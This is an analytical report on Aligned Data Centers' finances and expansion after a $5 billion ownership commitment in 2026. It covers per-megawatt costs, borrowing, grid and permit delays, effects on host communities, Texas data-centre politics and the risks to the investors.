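Aligned has published one recent figure that gives a rough building cost. In April 2026 it broke ground on Project Caprock, the 540 MW campus near Abernathy in northwest Texas, which Aligned Data Centers (2026) expected to "anchor $5B in investments", or about $9.3 million per megawatt. This $5 billion is the expected investment at one campus, announced three months before the owners made their own $5 billion commitment. Aligned did not break the figure down, but the figure probably excludes the chips, which usually cost more than the building that houses them.

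Figures for other projects are very different. The debt for the Oracle campus in Michigan comes to $14.4 million per megawatt. The *2025 PA Energy and Innovation Summit Fact Sheet* (2026) from Senator McCormick's office puts Aligned's 2 GW campus in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, at roughly $10 billion, or $5 million per megawatt. That looks too low for a campus that also needs its own power supply, and the figure may cover only a first phase.

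How much Aligned borrows matters even more than the cost per megawatt. The total Aligned can spend is the owners' money divided by the share of the cost they cover. AIP plans for $30 billion of equity in a total of $100 billion, and at that 30% share, $5 billion would support $16.7 billion of construction. The table shows how the added capacity changes, using $10 million per megawatt and the costs from Caprock and Michigan, one lower and one higher.

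| Cost per MW | No borrowing ($5 billion) | Half borrowed ($10 billion) | 70% borrowed ($16.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.3 million | 540 MW | 1,080 MW | 1,800 MW |
| $10 million | 500 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,670 MW |
| $14.4 million | 350 MW | 700 MW | 1,160 MW |

Borrowing 70% is realistic for buildings with good tenants. In November 2026, the investment firm Blue Owl bought a 54 MW data centre in Northern Virginia for $780 million, with banks lending $513 million, or 66% of the price (Cornfield, 2026, *Blue Owl Acquires Northern Virginia Data Center for $780M*). Borrowing that much is harder for an empty site with no lease, so Aligned would have to pay for more of the early work with equity.

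Aligned can add more than 1,670 MW by using the same equity more than once. The Virginia building carries $9.5 million of debt per megawatt. Suppose Aligned builds a megawatt for $10 million, using $3 million of equity and a $7 million construction loan. If it could then borrow $9.5 million against the finished megawatt, it could repay the construction loan and put $2.5 million into the next project. A second round on those terms would add almost 1,400 MW. But each round would take years, and the terms might be worse outside Northern Virginia, which is one of the most sought-after markets.

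The extra $5 billion probably won't pay for everything Aligned has planned. If 1 to 2 GW of the 6.4 GW is already running, the other 4.4 to 5.4 GW would cost $44–54 billion at $10 million per megawatt. The owners' 30% share would be $13–16 billion, and the $5 billion covers roughly a third of that. The remaining cost is somewhat lower than this estimate, since Aligned has already paid for part of the work on half-built sites.

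Aligned has other money to build with, including the rent it keeps after paying its lenders. It also says it intends to raise the limit on its $2.58 billion credit facility as it develops more sites. A new campus would therefore be weak evidence that the owners had contributed any of their $5 billion.

These figures all exclude tenants' costs, which start before the chips arrive. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists a tenant-funded $120 million fit-out of 169,600 square feet of data halls in an Aligned building in Plano, or about $700 per square foot. Aligned estimated that DFW-04, the Plano data centre that Lambda is due to occupy, would cost $161 million to build, or about $380 per square foot. A landlord that leaves an expensive fit-out to the tenant can report a much lower cost per megawatt, which might also help explain the figure for Shippingport.

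### How a planned megawatt becomes a working one

A developer has to complete seven main steps. Several of them overlap, and the order varies. For example, a developer may order transformers before it has a tenant, or sign a tenant before it has all its permits.

| Step | What it involves | How much extra money helps |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Buying a site close to power lines and fibre cables | A lot: the developer can outbid others and buy early |
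| Grid connection | The utility studies the new load, then builds lines and substations | A little: the developer can pay for the equipment but can't easily skip the queue |
| Permits | Zoning, building approval, and air permits for generators | Very little: agencies set the timetable |
| Tenant contract | A lease for most or all of the building | Indirectly: tenants favour landlords who can deliver on time |
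| Construction loan | Lenders advance money as the work proceeds | A lot: lenders want the owners' money in first |
| Equipment | Transformers, switchgear, batteries, generators and cooling units | A fair amount: the developer can order years ahead |
| Testing | Engineers run the systems at full load and cut the power to check the backups | Very little |

The $5 billion would be most useful for land, early equipment orders and the owners' share of construction costs. A developer without much cash may have to wait for a lease before it can borrow, and for a loan before it can order transformers. Aligned can now take more of these steps at the same time, although it would lose money on the equipment if it found no tenant.

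Lenders to DataBank, a competitor of Aligned, spread their risk by financing only part of its Red Oak campus near Dallas, even though DataBank had a large tenant. DataBank took out a $2 billion construction loan in April 2026 for the first three of eight planned buildings, according to The Real Deal's *DataBank lands more than $1B boost for Red Oak data center megacampus* (2026). The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Data Centers in Texas*, the state's register of data centres that qualify for a sales-tax exemption, lists Oracle as the occupant of four DataBank buildings at Red Oak.

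### Waiting for power

Grid connections are usually the hardest step to speed up. The wait in the US is three to five years, according to a March 2026 post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry. That range is only a rough guide, because waits vary a lot between utilities and the post is an argument for fuel cells as an alternative. With a five-year wait, a site that joined the queue on the day of the Aligned closing would get its connection in 2031.

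Developers also have to wait for equipment. In 2025, buyers commonly waited two years or more for large transformers, and the main makers of big gas turbines had already sold most of their output for the next several years. Aligned could shorten its wait by reserving factory slots for several campuses at once, which requires deposits but no construction permits. If every developer did this, the deposits would mostly determine who got the equipment first until the factories expanded.

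Developers have also begun to generate power on site. A solid oxide fuel cell turns natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction in a hot ceramic cell, without burning the gas. According to the Energy Central post, Bloom Energy can deploy its fuel cells in 90 days, and they convert about 60% of the gas's energy into electricity. In April, Oracle (2026) announced that a campus in New Mexico would use up to 2.45 GW of Bloom's cells in place of gas turbines and diesel generators.

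Buyers may soon have to queue for fuel cells too. The Energy Central post puts Bloom's planned factory expansion at 2 GW a year, so the New Mexico campus alone could use more than a year of that extra output. The 90 days also can't include much of the time a developer spends getting permits and a gas supply.

Batteries are a cheaper way to get a grid connection early. A utility must be able to supply all its customers in the few hours when demand is highest, so it may refuse to connect a new data centre until it has upgraded its lines. If a battery can carry part of the data centre's load in those hours, the utility can connect the site sooner. In October 2025 Calibrant Energy agreed to supply a battery to Aligned's Pacific Northwest campus. It can deliver 31 MW for two hours and should let the campus open "several years earlier", according to Energy-Storage.news' *Calibrant to deliver BESS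 for Pacific Northwest data centre* (2025).

Calibrant develops and owns such equipment, so Aligned may not have to pay for the battery upfront. Aligned's description of Calibrant shows that Macquarie Asset Management owned both companies when they announced the project. The battery is also small compared with Aligned's plans. It could help a campus through a short peak in demand, but it produces no electricity and could not run a 540 MW campus.

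### Project Caprock

Caprock shows how fast Aligned can build when power is close by. Aligned bought the land from Outlaw Mining TUCO in September 2025, according to Baxtel, and broke ground in April 2026. It expects the first of the six buildings, LBB-01, to enter service in the first quarter of 2027, 16 to 18 months after it bought the land and less than a year after construction began.

This is much shorter than a three-to-five-year wait for a grid connection, probably because of the location. The neighbouring plot, which Aligned leases to the cloud company Fluidstack, is next to a substation called TUCO, owned by the utility Xcel Energy. The previous owner shared the substation's name and may have been a cryptocurrency miner that chose the land for its power. Caprock is also outside the main Texas grid, ERCOT, and Xcel supplies it through the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of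 the central US.

Aligned says it is building and paying for the electrical equipment that connects the Caprock campus, while Xcel provides the power. The "dedicated power infrastructure" it advertises there seems to mean this equipment rather than a private power station. Funding the equipment is one of the few ways a developer can use its own money to speed up a grid connection. Aligned also promises that the arrangement will protect local electricity customers from extra costs.

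The campus already has a tenant for its first building, LBB-01. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts registered the building effective 10 July 2026, with Lambda as both occupant and operator. The same register lists Anthropic as the occupant of Fluidstack's site next door. Fluidstack only leases land from Aligned and its data centre is a separate project, so that listing does not make Anthropic a tenant of Caprock's six buildings.

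If the six buildings are equal in size, each will have about 90 MW. *Aligned Abernathy*, Aligned Data Centers' page for the campus, describes backup power in 2 MW blocks with at least one spare, so a 90 MW building would need about 45 blocks plus spares. Aligned has to install and test each block, along with the generators and cooling. In November 2026 Baxtel still listed LBB-01 as under construction. Aligned hasn't announced opening dates for the other five buildings, which account for most of the 540 MW.

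Those buildings may face stricter rules. In the summer of 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott called for a ban on data centres in rural areas, according to The Real Deal. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* then reported a new moratorium on data-centre approvals in the state. Caprock has an advantage because it started in April, but it is unclear whether the later buildings need further approvals that the moratorium could delay.

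Developers have tried to keep Governor Abbott's support. In August, *Governor Abbott announces data center compliance with Texas standards* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) listed Stack Infrastructure, Anthropic and Nightpeak Energy as companies that had promised to follow his standards on the grid, water and local communities. Aligned has also publicly supported the initiative.

### What Aligned has done since the closing

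Aligned's largest new start is Project Phoenix, the 2 GW campus in Shippingport. The borough council approved zoning changes in January 2026 for up to three data centres of more than 600,000 square feet each (Troy, *Sprawling data center campus proposed next to old Bruce Mansfield power plant*, 2026). Aligned announced the groundbreaking on 10 September (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *A massive data center breaks ground near former coal plant campus*, 2026).

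Phoenix is to run on gas-fed fuel cells, which need a state air permit. The regulator announced at the end of October that it planned to approve the permit, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *DEP Ready to OK Gas Fuel Cells* (2026). It held a public hearing on 3 December, where many people opposed the application and construction unions supported it. Aligned was still seeking the permit the next day, according to Jad's *As residents worry about emissions* (2026). Aligned had therefore started work on the campus almost three months earlier without final permission for its power supply.

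When the buyers signed, Yahia told Essaid that AIP and its partners wanted to build power capacity "captive to these data centres" so that they would not compete with consumers for electricity. The choice fits that aim, and Phoenix would be a very large example. Neither Aligned nor its owners have disclosed who will pay for the fuel cells.

The Phoenix campus alone could use up the extra $5 billion. At $10 million per megawatt, it would cost $20 billion, and the owners' 30% share would be $6 billion. If the senator's figure of $10 billion is right, the owners' share would be $3 billion. Caprock would need another $1.5 billion on the same terms, which would leave $500 million for the rest of the company.

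Aligned also raised $1.183 billion a week after the closing in its first note sale since 2023, according to the company. The full amount would build about 118 MW at $10 million per megawatt, but only part of it is for new construction.

In late October Aligned introduced Delta Cube 3.0, a new version of the air-cooling unit, which it developed with the equipment maker Munters. The unit removes 10% more heat and uses energy 10% more efficiently in the same space, according to Baxtel's summary of the company's announcement. This could help Aligned fit more computing into a hall that has spare power. It would not help much at a site limited by its grid connection, because it saves only a small amount of electricity.

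Aligned does not appear to have announced the opening of a new data centre between the closing and early December 2026. The closest candidate is DFW-04 in Plano. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists its completion date as October 2026, but construction began in October 2024, long before the new owners took over. The battery in the Pacific Northwest should also start up in 2026, but neither Aligned nor Calibrant appears to have confirmed that it is running.

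## What do host communities gain and lose?

When the sale closed, Aligned Data Centers promised to keep creating local jobs, training workers, reusing old industrial sites, widening the tax base and strengthening the grid. Its record is strongest on reusing old sites. The campuses bring plenty of construction work but probably few permanent jobs for the money spent, and governments give up much of the tax they could have collected. Other customers' electricity bills could rise or fall, depending mostly on what regulators make data centres pay.

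In Frederick, Maryland, Aligned is building on the grounds of a former aluminium smelter, according to Data Center Dynamics. Its site in Perkins Township, in northern Ohio, was a car-equipment factory dating from the Second World War, Mission Critical reported. In Coshocton County, also in Ohio, Aligned plans a campus on the site of the Conesville coal plant, which closed in 2020. The closure cost the area hundreds of jobs and badly hurt the school district's finances, according to an Ohio House of Representatives document. Old industrial sites often have high-capacity power lines nearby, which also makes them commercially attractive to Aligned. The company builds on other land too, such as the former rose farm in Glendale.

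### Jobs

Most of the jobs come during construction. Aligned expects thousands of construction jobs and "hundreds" of permanent ones in Coshocton, according to The National Law Review's *Aligned Data Centers Expands in Ohio with New Mega-Scale AI Campus*. In Perkins Township, administrator Gary Boyle told News 5 Cleveland that local trades had "done extremely well" from the building work.

Bloomberg Government notes that data centres create a small fraction of the permanent jobs that factories do. Amazon expected a $7.8 billion expansion in Ohio to create 230 direct jobs, or one for every $34 million, according to Commercial Property Executive's *Aligned Eyes $200M Data Center Campus in Ohio Debut*. At that rate, a $5 billion campus would employ about 150 people. Hundreds of jobs in Coshocton would be a lot for one site, unless Aligned is counting its tenants' staff and regular contractors.

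Aligned Data Centers says in *A Guide for Our Neighbors* (2026) that its full-time operations jobs pay six-figure salaries on average, and that each direct data-centre job can support more than six others in the local economy. Amazon expected only about four. Such estimates depend heavily on which jobs would have existed anyway, so they are a weak basis for a town's budget.

Aligned also works with schools and colleges on a training programme, the Aligned Academy, but the guide does not give the number of students it has trained or hired.

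### Who keeps the tax

Perkins Township's trustees, school board and career centre agreed to put 70% of the new tax on Aligned's buildings back into the project for 30 years, News 5 Cleveland reports. They share the other 30% and still collect all the tax on the land. Aligned also paid the township $325,000 upfront, most of which went to the school district.

Whether that was a good deal depends on the alternative. An extra $3 million a year is clearly better than an empty factory, but the township gave away too much if Aligned would have come for a smaller concession.

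Coshocton's arrangement protects schools better. It uses tax increment financing, in which the tax on new development pays off the project's costs. Aligned's property taxes are to repay part of a state loan for preparing the site, while the schools receive a payment equal to the full amount they would normally get. Other local services may receive little of the money until the debt is repaid.

States give up sales tax as well. Ohio can waive some or all of it for a data-centre company that invests $100 million over three years and has an annual payroll above $1.5 million, or about 15 people at $100,000 each. At Ohio's rate of 5.75%, fully exempting $1 billion of servers costs the state $57.5 million, and companies typically replace servers every three to five years. Bloomberg Government puts Ohio's expected loss at $142 million in one fiscal year. The Texas exemption costs over $1 billion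 a year, according to The Texas Tribune. The first building at Project Caprock is on Texas's register of qualifying data centres.

Aligned prefers to cite Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centres provide nearly half of property tax revenue. But Loudoun has the world's densest cluster of data centres, so a township with one campus should expect much less.

### Water, generators and noise

Aligned's newer campuses should draw little water, because their cooling systems recirculate it. The company compares the first fill to a day's summer water use on 60 acres of corn, or about 240,000 gallons. It also cites the mayor of Northlake, Illinois, as saying that one laundromat used more than two and a half times as much water as Aligned's two buildings there, but does not give the gallons or the period. If the comparison is accurate, Sustainalytics was probably wrong to label the Northlake site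 water-based. All the local examples in Aligned's guide are American, so the guide is of little help to residents of São Paulo, Querétaro or Santiago.

Backup generators caused Aligned's best-documented dispute. In May 2023 it asked the Maryland Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, to approve 168 3-MW diesel generators in Frederick, according to the commission's *Provisional Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* (2023). Together they could produce 504 MW, as much as a power station. Aligned wanted an exemption from the state's full review of generating stations. Environmental groups, including Clean Water Action and the Montgomery Countryside Alliance, opposed it. The commission refused to disregard the generators' combined capacity, citing its duty to consider the climate.

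Aligned pulled out that October. In its *PSC Letter of Withdrawal* (2023), it argued that emergency generators not connected to the grid could not be "generating stations". It also warned that the decision had sent a "perhaps fatal" signal to the industry, as quoted in Conduit Street's *Governor Moore “Disappointed” in PSC Data Center Decision, Working on Legislative Remedy* (2023).

After opponents won before the regulator, the state changed the law. Aligned lobbied for the change in its *Support of the Critical Infrastructure Streamlining Act of 2024* (2024), and both chambers passed the bill unanimously, according to BLDUP's *Maryland Formally Welcomes Data Centers to the State*. The law took effect on 1 July 2024. Aligned applied that day for an air permit for the same 168 generators, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Notice of Air Quality Draft Permit to Construct*.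 The plan included equipment to clean each large generator's exhaust, and residents could comment at a public meeting in December.

Aligned says that it tests its generators four times a year and that they otherwise sit idle more than 99% of the time, so they would pollute far less than a power station of the same size. But most of them could run at once in a long blackout.

Neighbours in West Jordan, Utah, complain about noise from Aligned's campus. One compared it to ten lawnmowers, and a reporter's meter showed 70 decibels about a block away, according to KSL's *Some data center companies are working to be 'good neighbors'*. Aligned's guide likens the sound of its cooling systems to a normal conversation, which is around 60 decibels, or roughly half as loud as the reporter's reading. The company replied that the noise came from backup generators, which it seldom runs, and that it complies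 with state and local guidelines. Several weeks of measurements could show how often the noise occurs, which a single reading can't.

One West Jordan resident also said she could not sell her home. Aligned answers such worries by citing a rise of about 68% in Loudoun County home values between 2015 and 2025. Without a comparison to similar places, that figure does not show how data centres affected prices, and a county average reveals little about the value of a house one block from a data centre.

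### How a data centre changes other people's bills

Much of a utility's spending is on lines and power plants, which cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. If a utility has $1 billion of these fixed costs a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre that buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 230 MW, cuts that to 8.3 cents if the utility has spare capacity. If the utility must spend another $300 million a year to serve the data centre, the figure rises to 10.8 cents.

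Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that growing demand had "tended to depress retail electricity prices in recent years" at the state level. Aligned quotes this finding in its guide but concedes that it holds only "under the right conditions". A state average can hide local increases, and the effect of past growth on prices is a poor predictor of future effects once spare capacity runs out.

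A data centre can raise other customers' bills even if it pays for its own power line, because it also competes with them for electricity. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour usually sets the price for everyone. If 500 MW of new demand requires a plant that charges $10 more per megawatt-hour than the previous most expensive one, customers already using 10,000 MW pay an extra $100,000 for that hour.

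Regulators and utilities have several ways to protect other customers:

- **Upfront payment:** The data centre pays for the lines and substations that serve it.
- **Minimum bills:** It pays for most of the capacity it reserved even if it uses less. If new equipment costs $30 million a year and the data centre never opens, 500,000 households would otherwise owe $60 each. A minimum bill covering 80% would cut that to $12.
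- **Exit fees and collateral:** The utility can recover its costs if the customer leaves or goes bankrupt.
- **Self-supply:** The data centre builds its own generation, which eases competition for grid power but can bring emissions closer to residents, a concern behind the opposition to Aligned's fuel cells in Shippingport.

Georgia Power, which uses the first three, estimates that large customers will save a typical household $102 a year. The utility profits from selling to data centres, so an independent estimate would be more convincing. Aligned says it covers the full cost of its electricity and on-site generation, but does not publish the contract terms that would show this. Its tenants often pay the power bill, so their promises matter too. Amazon, for example, signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, which commits companies to shielding other customers from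 such costs.

### Governor Abbott's initiative

Abbott's initiative consists of orders to Texas regulators and proposals for new laws. It began on 10 June 2026 with a letter to the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, the main grid's operator, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). On 3 August he also ordered an audit and barred projects from proceeding until it was finished, according to the office's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

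| What it asks of data centres | How binding it is |
|---|---|
| Pay for the electrical infrastructure they need | Binding where the commission adopts rules |
| Disclose tax breaks, power and water use, noise measures and owners | Required by the audit; projects that fail can be refused a grid connection |
| Use water-efficient cooling, keep back from neighbours and limit noise | Proposed for legislation |
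| Give up outdated tax incentives | Proposed for legislation |

ERCOT had requests for more than 474 GW of new connections, over five times its record peak demand, and about 90% came from data centres. Refusing a connection is therefore a serious threat. The initiative also had some effect before the audit. In July another developer, Diode, dropped a project that it said fell short of Abbott's directives, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026).

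At least 43 companies endorsed the audit within two weeks, The Texas Tribune reported. Jim Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project, called it "very performative". Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent, objected in her campaign's *STATEMENT* (2026) that a governor's guidelines "aren't laws". Her objection is right for the water and noise standards, but less so for grid connections, which regulators can refuse.

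Aligned's endorsement creates no new obligation. The company repeated its promises to fund grid equipment, cool its data centers without consuming water and limit noise, but set no measurable targets or penalties. It did not mention the sales-tax break that Abbott wants to end.

Hinojosa then beat Abbott in the November election. She had pledged an "immediate moratorium" until the Legislature passes protections, and wants data-centre companies to hire union labour and stop using non-disclosure agreements (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Aligned says it does not ask communities to sign such agreements. Two weeks after the election, state environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-centre permits (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Caprock's later buildings could still face a new pause. The campus is outside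 ERCOT's grid, but Abbott said his freeze on connections applied statewide.

### What the sale changes

Most of these effects would be the same under any owner. The Frederick dispute, for example, happened while Macquarie's funds owned the company. New York's one-year moratorium on data centres of 50 MW or more, reported by ESG Dive, applies regardless of owner.

The new owners' money could make the effects larger and bring them sooner. Schaap wrote that the deal would let Aligned "move quicker and build bigger than ever before". For host communities, that means more construction work and tax revenue, but also more demand on the grid and less time to negotiate.

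Foreign ownership could also become a political problem in Texas. Gina Hinojosa's campaign criticised foreign-owned data centres in rural areas in *NEW* (2026), and MGX now owns part of a company building one near Abernathy. Texas regulators have asked lawmakers to extend the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act to large data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026). That law mainly targets companies tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, so it would probably not affect MGX unless Texas added the United Arab Emirates. The audit's disclosure rule is a more immediate issue because Aligned may have to tell regulators who controls it if it seeks a new ERCOT connection. The consortium has not made that information public.

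## How could the buyers lose money?

The buyers can profit from Aligned by keeping whatever rent is left each year after running costs and interest, and by eventually selling the company for more than they put into it. New campuses help with both, provided a finished building is worth more than it cost.

The yearly income is probably thin for now. If Aligned has 1 GW running at $100 per kilowatt a month, the bottom of the CRE Finance Council's range, and tenants pay the operating costs, the rent would be $1.2 billion a year. The buyers' equity is reportedly $21 billion. If the other $19 billion is all debt at 6%, interest would be $1.14 billion a year, leaving the owners about $60 million. With 2 GW running, they would keep about $1.26 billion, a 6% return on their equity. Most of the profit therefore has to come from campuses that Aligned has yet to finish and from the price a later buyer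 pays.

Debt magnifies the effect of any change in that price on the buyers' equity. The table illustrates this and is not a forecast. It assumes a starting value of $40 billion and unchanged debt, and compares the reported equity of $21 billion with the 30% equity share in AIP's overall plan.

| Fall in Aligned's value | Owners' loss with $21 billion of equity | Owners' loss with $12 billion of equity |
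|---|---|---|
| 10% ($4 billion) | 19% | 33% |
| 20% ($8 billion) | 38% | 67% |
| 30% ($12 billion) | 57% | 100% |

A 10% rise in value would likewise add 19% to the $21 billion. If Aligned borrows 70% of the cost of its new campuses, its owners will be more exposed to changes in value than they were at closing.

### Tenants who leave or stop paying

A lease of 10 to 15 years covers only part of a building's life, and a buyer's profit can depend on the years after it ends. Blackstone's purchase of stakes in Amazon's data centres is an example. The buildings were valued at $5.0 billion, with first-year income of 7% of that value and rent rises of 2.75% a year, according to secwatch.observer's *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Rent over the 12 years of the first lease would total about $4.9 billion, so before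 counting any debt, the buyers would roughly get their money back. Their profit would depend on what the buildings are worth in about 2038, which Global Data Center Hub argues will depend mainly on their power contracts.

*Blackstone's data centre trust buys 75% of 13 AWS buildings* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Amazon leases can run for up to 32 years with extensions. Extensions help a landlord less than their length suggests. If the contract sets the renewal rent in advance, the tenant will usually stay when that rent is below the market rate and bargain or leave when it is above.

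Before a lease ends, the landlord's main protection is the tenant's ability to pay. Investment-grade companies pay over 90% of the rent at the four campuses behind Aligned's July 2026 notes, which is good evidence but covers only those campuses. Lambda, a neocloud, is probably a riskier tenant than a hyperscaler. Neoclouds have borrowed heavily to build, and their shares fell sharply in early November. CoreWeave, one of the largest, was heading for an 18% fall in two days, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). If Lambda failed, Aligned could offer the halls to someone else, but might have to accept a lower rent and some empty months.

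### A handful of customers

If hyperscalers really make up more than 80% of Aligned's business, a decision by one of them could hurt the whole company. Suppose Aligned collects $100 of rent and pays $10 in running costs and $50 in interest, leaving $40 for the owners. Losing a tenant that pays $30 would leave the owners $10, so a 30% fall in rent would cut their income by 75%.

Those few customers are also some of the world's strongest companies. Amazon has an AA credit rating, only two notches below the top, and seems very unlikely to default on a data-centre lease soon. But they have less spare cash than they did. The combined free cash flow (the money left after running the business and paying for investment) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier, and in the latest quarter it was negative at all of them except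 Microsoft (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Microsoft's cash flow beat forecasts in October, while some rivals were turning more to capital markets (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears*, 2026).

If hyperscalers run short of cash, Aligned's new campuses are at greater risk than its existing leases. Hyperscalers can recover quickly by building and leasing less, and would do that long before they stopped paying rent. Aligned would keep most of its current income but might have no tenants for its next few gigawatts of capacity, which have to supply much of the buyers' profit.

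### Chips that outgrow the building

Alphabet, Google's parent, expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centres seven to 40 years, Fitzgerald reports. A 12-year lease could therefore span two sets of servers. If the second set draws far more power per rack than the building can cool, the tenant has a good reason to move when the lease ends.

The CRE Finance Council's estimate for converting an older 10 MW facility to liquid cooling works out at $5–10 million per megawatt, compared with around $10 million per megawatt for new capacity. At the top of that range, an outdated building is worth little more than its land, shell and power connection.

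Aligned's liquid cooling leaves it better placed than many landlords, and the power connection would still be useful after a change of chips. However, Aligned hasn't disclosed how many of its running halls can take dense AI racks. The older air-cooled halls are most at risk, though they could still suit ordinary cloud computing, probably at a lower rent.

### Power that arrives late

If power arrives late, the developer pays interest on a building that earns nothing. For a 90 MW building that cost $900 million, with 70% of the money borrowed at 6%, each month of delay costs $3.2 million in interest and postpones about $11 million of rent, at $125 per kilowatt per month. Most of that rent comes later if the lease runs for its full term from the day the building opens. The loss is much larger if the tenant can claim compensation or cancel the lease.

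Delays are already affecting at least one hyperscaler. Microsoft's capital spending rose to $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but analysts had predicted more. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the figure reflected some late deliveries of third-party capacity. Microsoft also cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion. Hood did not name the suppliers, so her statement is not evidence that Aligned was one of them.

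Aligned can limit losses by building a campus in stages and waiting for firm power before it spends on the next hall. It took more risk at Shippingport, where it broke ground before it had the air permit for its fuel cells. If regulators refused the permit, Aligned would have a site prepared for 2 GW and no approved way to power it.

### Refinancing at higher rates

Data-centre landlords rarely pay off their debts from rent alone. They replace old loans with new ones, so they depend on interest rates when each loan comes due.

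Interest rates have risen, which could make Aligned's debt more expensive to refinance. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 1.3% when Aligned sold its first securitised notes in August 2021. On 5 November 2026 it closed at 4.84% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). If lenders want the same margin over government bonds as before, replacing that $1.35 billion issue would cost Aligned about $48 million more a year. Across $19 billion of debt, each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost $190 million a year.

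Higher rates also lower the price of the buildings, because investors can earn more elsewhere. If investors demanded a yearly income of 8% of the price instead of 7%, a building with the same rent would lose 12.5% of its value. A fall of that size across Aligned would cut $21 billion of equity by about 24%.

Built-in rent rises of 2.75% a year offset some of this, increasing rent by about 15% over five years. Aligned's notes from July 2026 also shouldn't need refinancing until about 2031. Still, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, suggests that AI investment may itself be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. It also reports government bond yields near two-decade highs in several advanced economies.

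### Too many data centres

If developers build more than tenants need, rents fall on new leases and later on renewals. Developers with high costs would lose money first. A megawatt that rents for $1.2 million a year is worth $17.1 million at a 7% yield, so a developer that built it for $14.4 million, the cost at the Michigan campus, gains $2.7 million. If rents fall by a fifth and buyers want an 8% yield, the same megawatt is worth $12 million and that developer loses $2.4 million. A developer that built it for $10 million would still make a profit.

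Leases and spending plans in late 2026 showed little sign of a glut. The four hyperscalers in Fitzgerald's count spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and planned $720–740 billion for the full year. Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in 2027. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood told analysts.

Rents also look strong. In June, Digital Realty agreed to buy Blackstone's stakes in three Northern Virginia data centres with a combined 288 MW, valuing the centres at $7.8 billion, according to Blackstone (2026). The expected yield of over 6.5% implies income of at least $147 per kilowatt a month, near the top of the CRE Finance Council's range for 2025. But tenants may have agreed those rents well before June, so they might not reflect a recent change in the market.

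Hyperscalers have leased all the space in those three buildings, and the 12 QTS data centres that KBRA rated in July were also full. But owners tend to sell or borrow against their best buildings, so full ones are overrepresented in such deals. A rise in vacancy across a whole market, or in unleased space under construction, would be a much better warning of oversupply.

Political opposition could prevent a glut, but it could also hurt Aligned. After voters backed limits on data centres in November, Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, estimated that developers would drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the US. He also predicted that growth in technology companies' spending would peak in 2027, rather than in 2028 or 2029 as he had previously expected. Fewer new sites would make Aligned's running data centres more valuable, but some of its own planned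 campuses could be among those dropped.

The owners would gain overall only if the gain on running capacity exceeded the loss on planned capacity, and Aligned has not published how much of its capacity is running and how much is planned. Its Latin American campuses might benefit either way. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, told a conference in November that every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the US.

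### The argument that it is a bubble

All these risks would be worse if much of the demand for AI computing were funded by money circulating within the industry. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it renting computers from a neocloud. The neocloud buys chips from the chipmaker and leases halls from a landlord, and the landlord borrows against the lease. Each can report growing business, even though nobody outside the chain has paid for an AI service. If the chipmaker stops investing, the AI company cuts its spending, the neocloud struggles to pay rent, and the lease securing the landlord's debt loses value.

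Aligned has a loop of this kind. Nvidia belongs to AIP, which owns part of Aligned. Aligned houses Lambda, which buys Nvidia's chips. The sums aren't public and may be modest, and the loop can be sound if enough customers pay for Lambda's service. But a landlord with a dozen tenants may think it has spread its risk when all of them depend on the same investors.

In its November report, the Bank of England describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. It estimates the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Many of these commitments are leases and guarantees that support special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own particular projects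 and borrow for them. Such a lease commits the hyperscaler to debt-like payments and is the main security for the landlord's lenders. If investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, the hyperscalers and these lenders could get into trouble at the same time.

Some of that was already happening in the stock market in the autumn. Shares in companies linked to data centres lost $4.2 trillion between June and mid-November, nearly half of what they had gained over the previous year, according to EconoTimes' *Data-Center-Linked Stocks Lose $4.2 Trillion in Market Value Since June* (2026). On 5 November alone, Nvidia fell 9.3% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, having fallen more than 10% from its recent peak. In *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, Deutscher (2026) reported further losses on 25 November.

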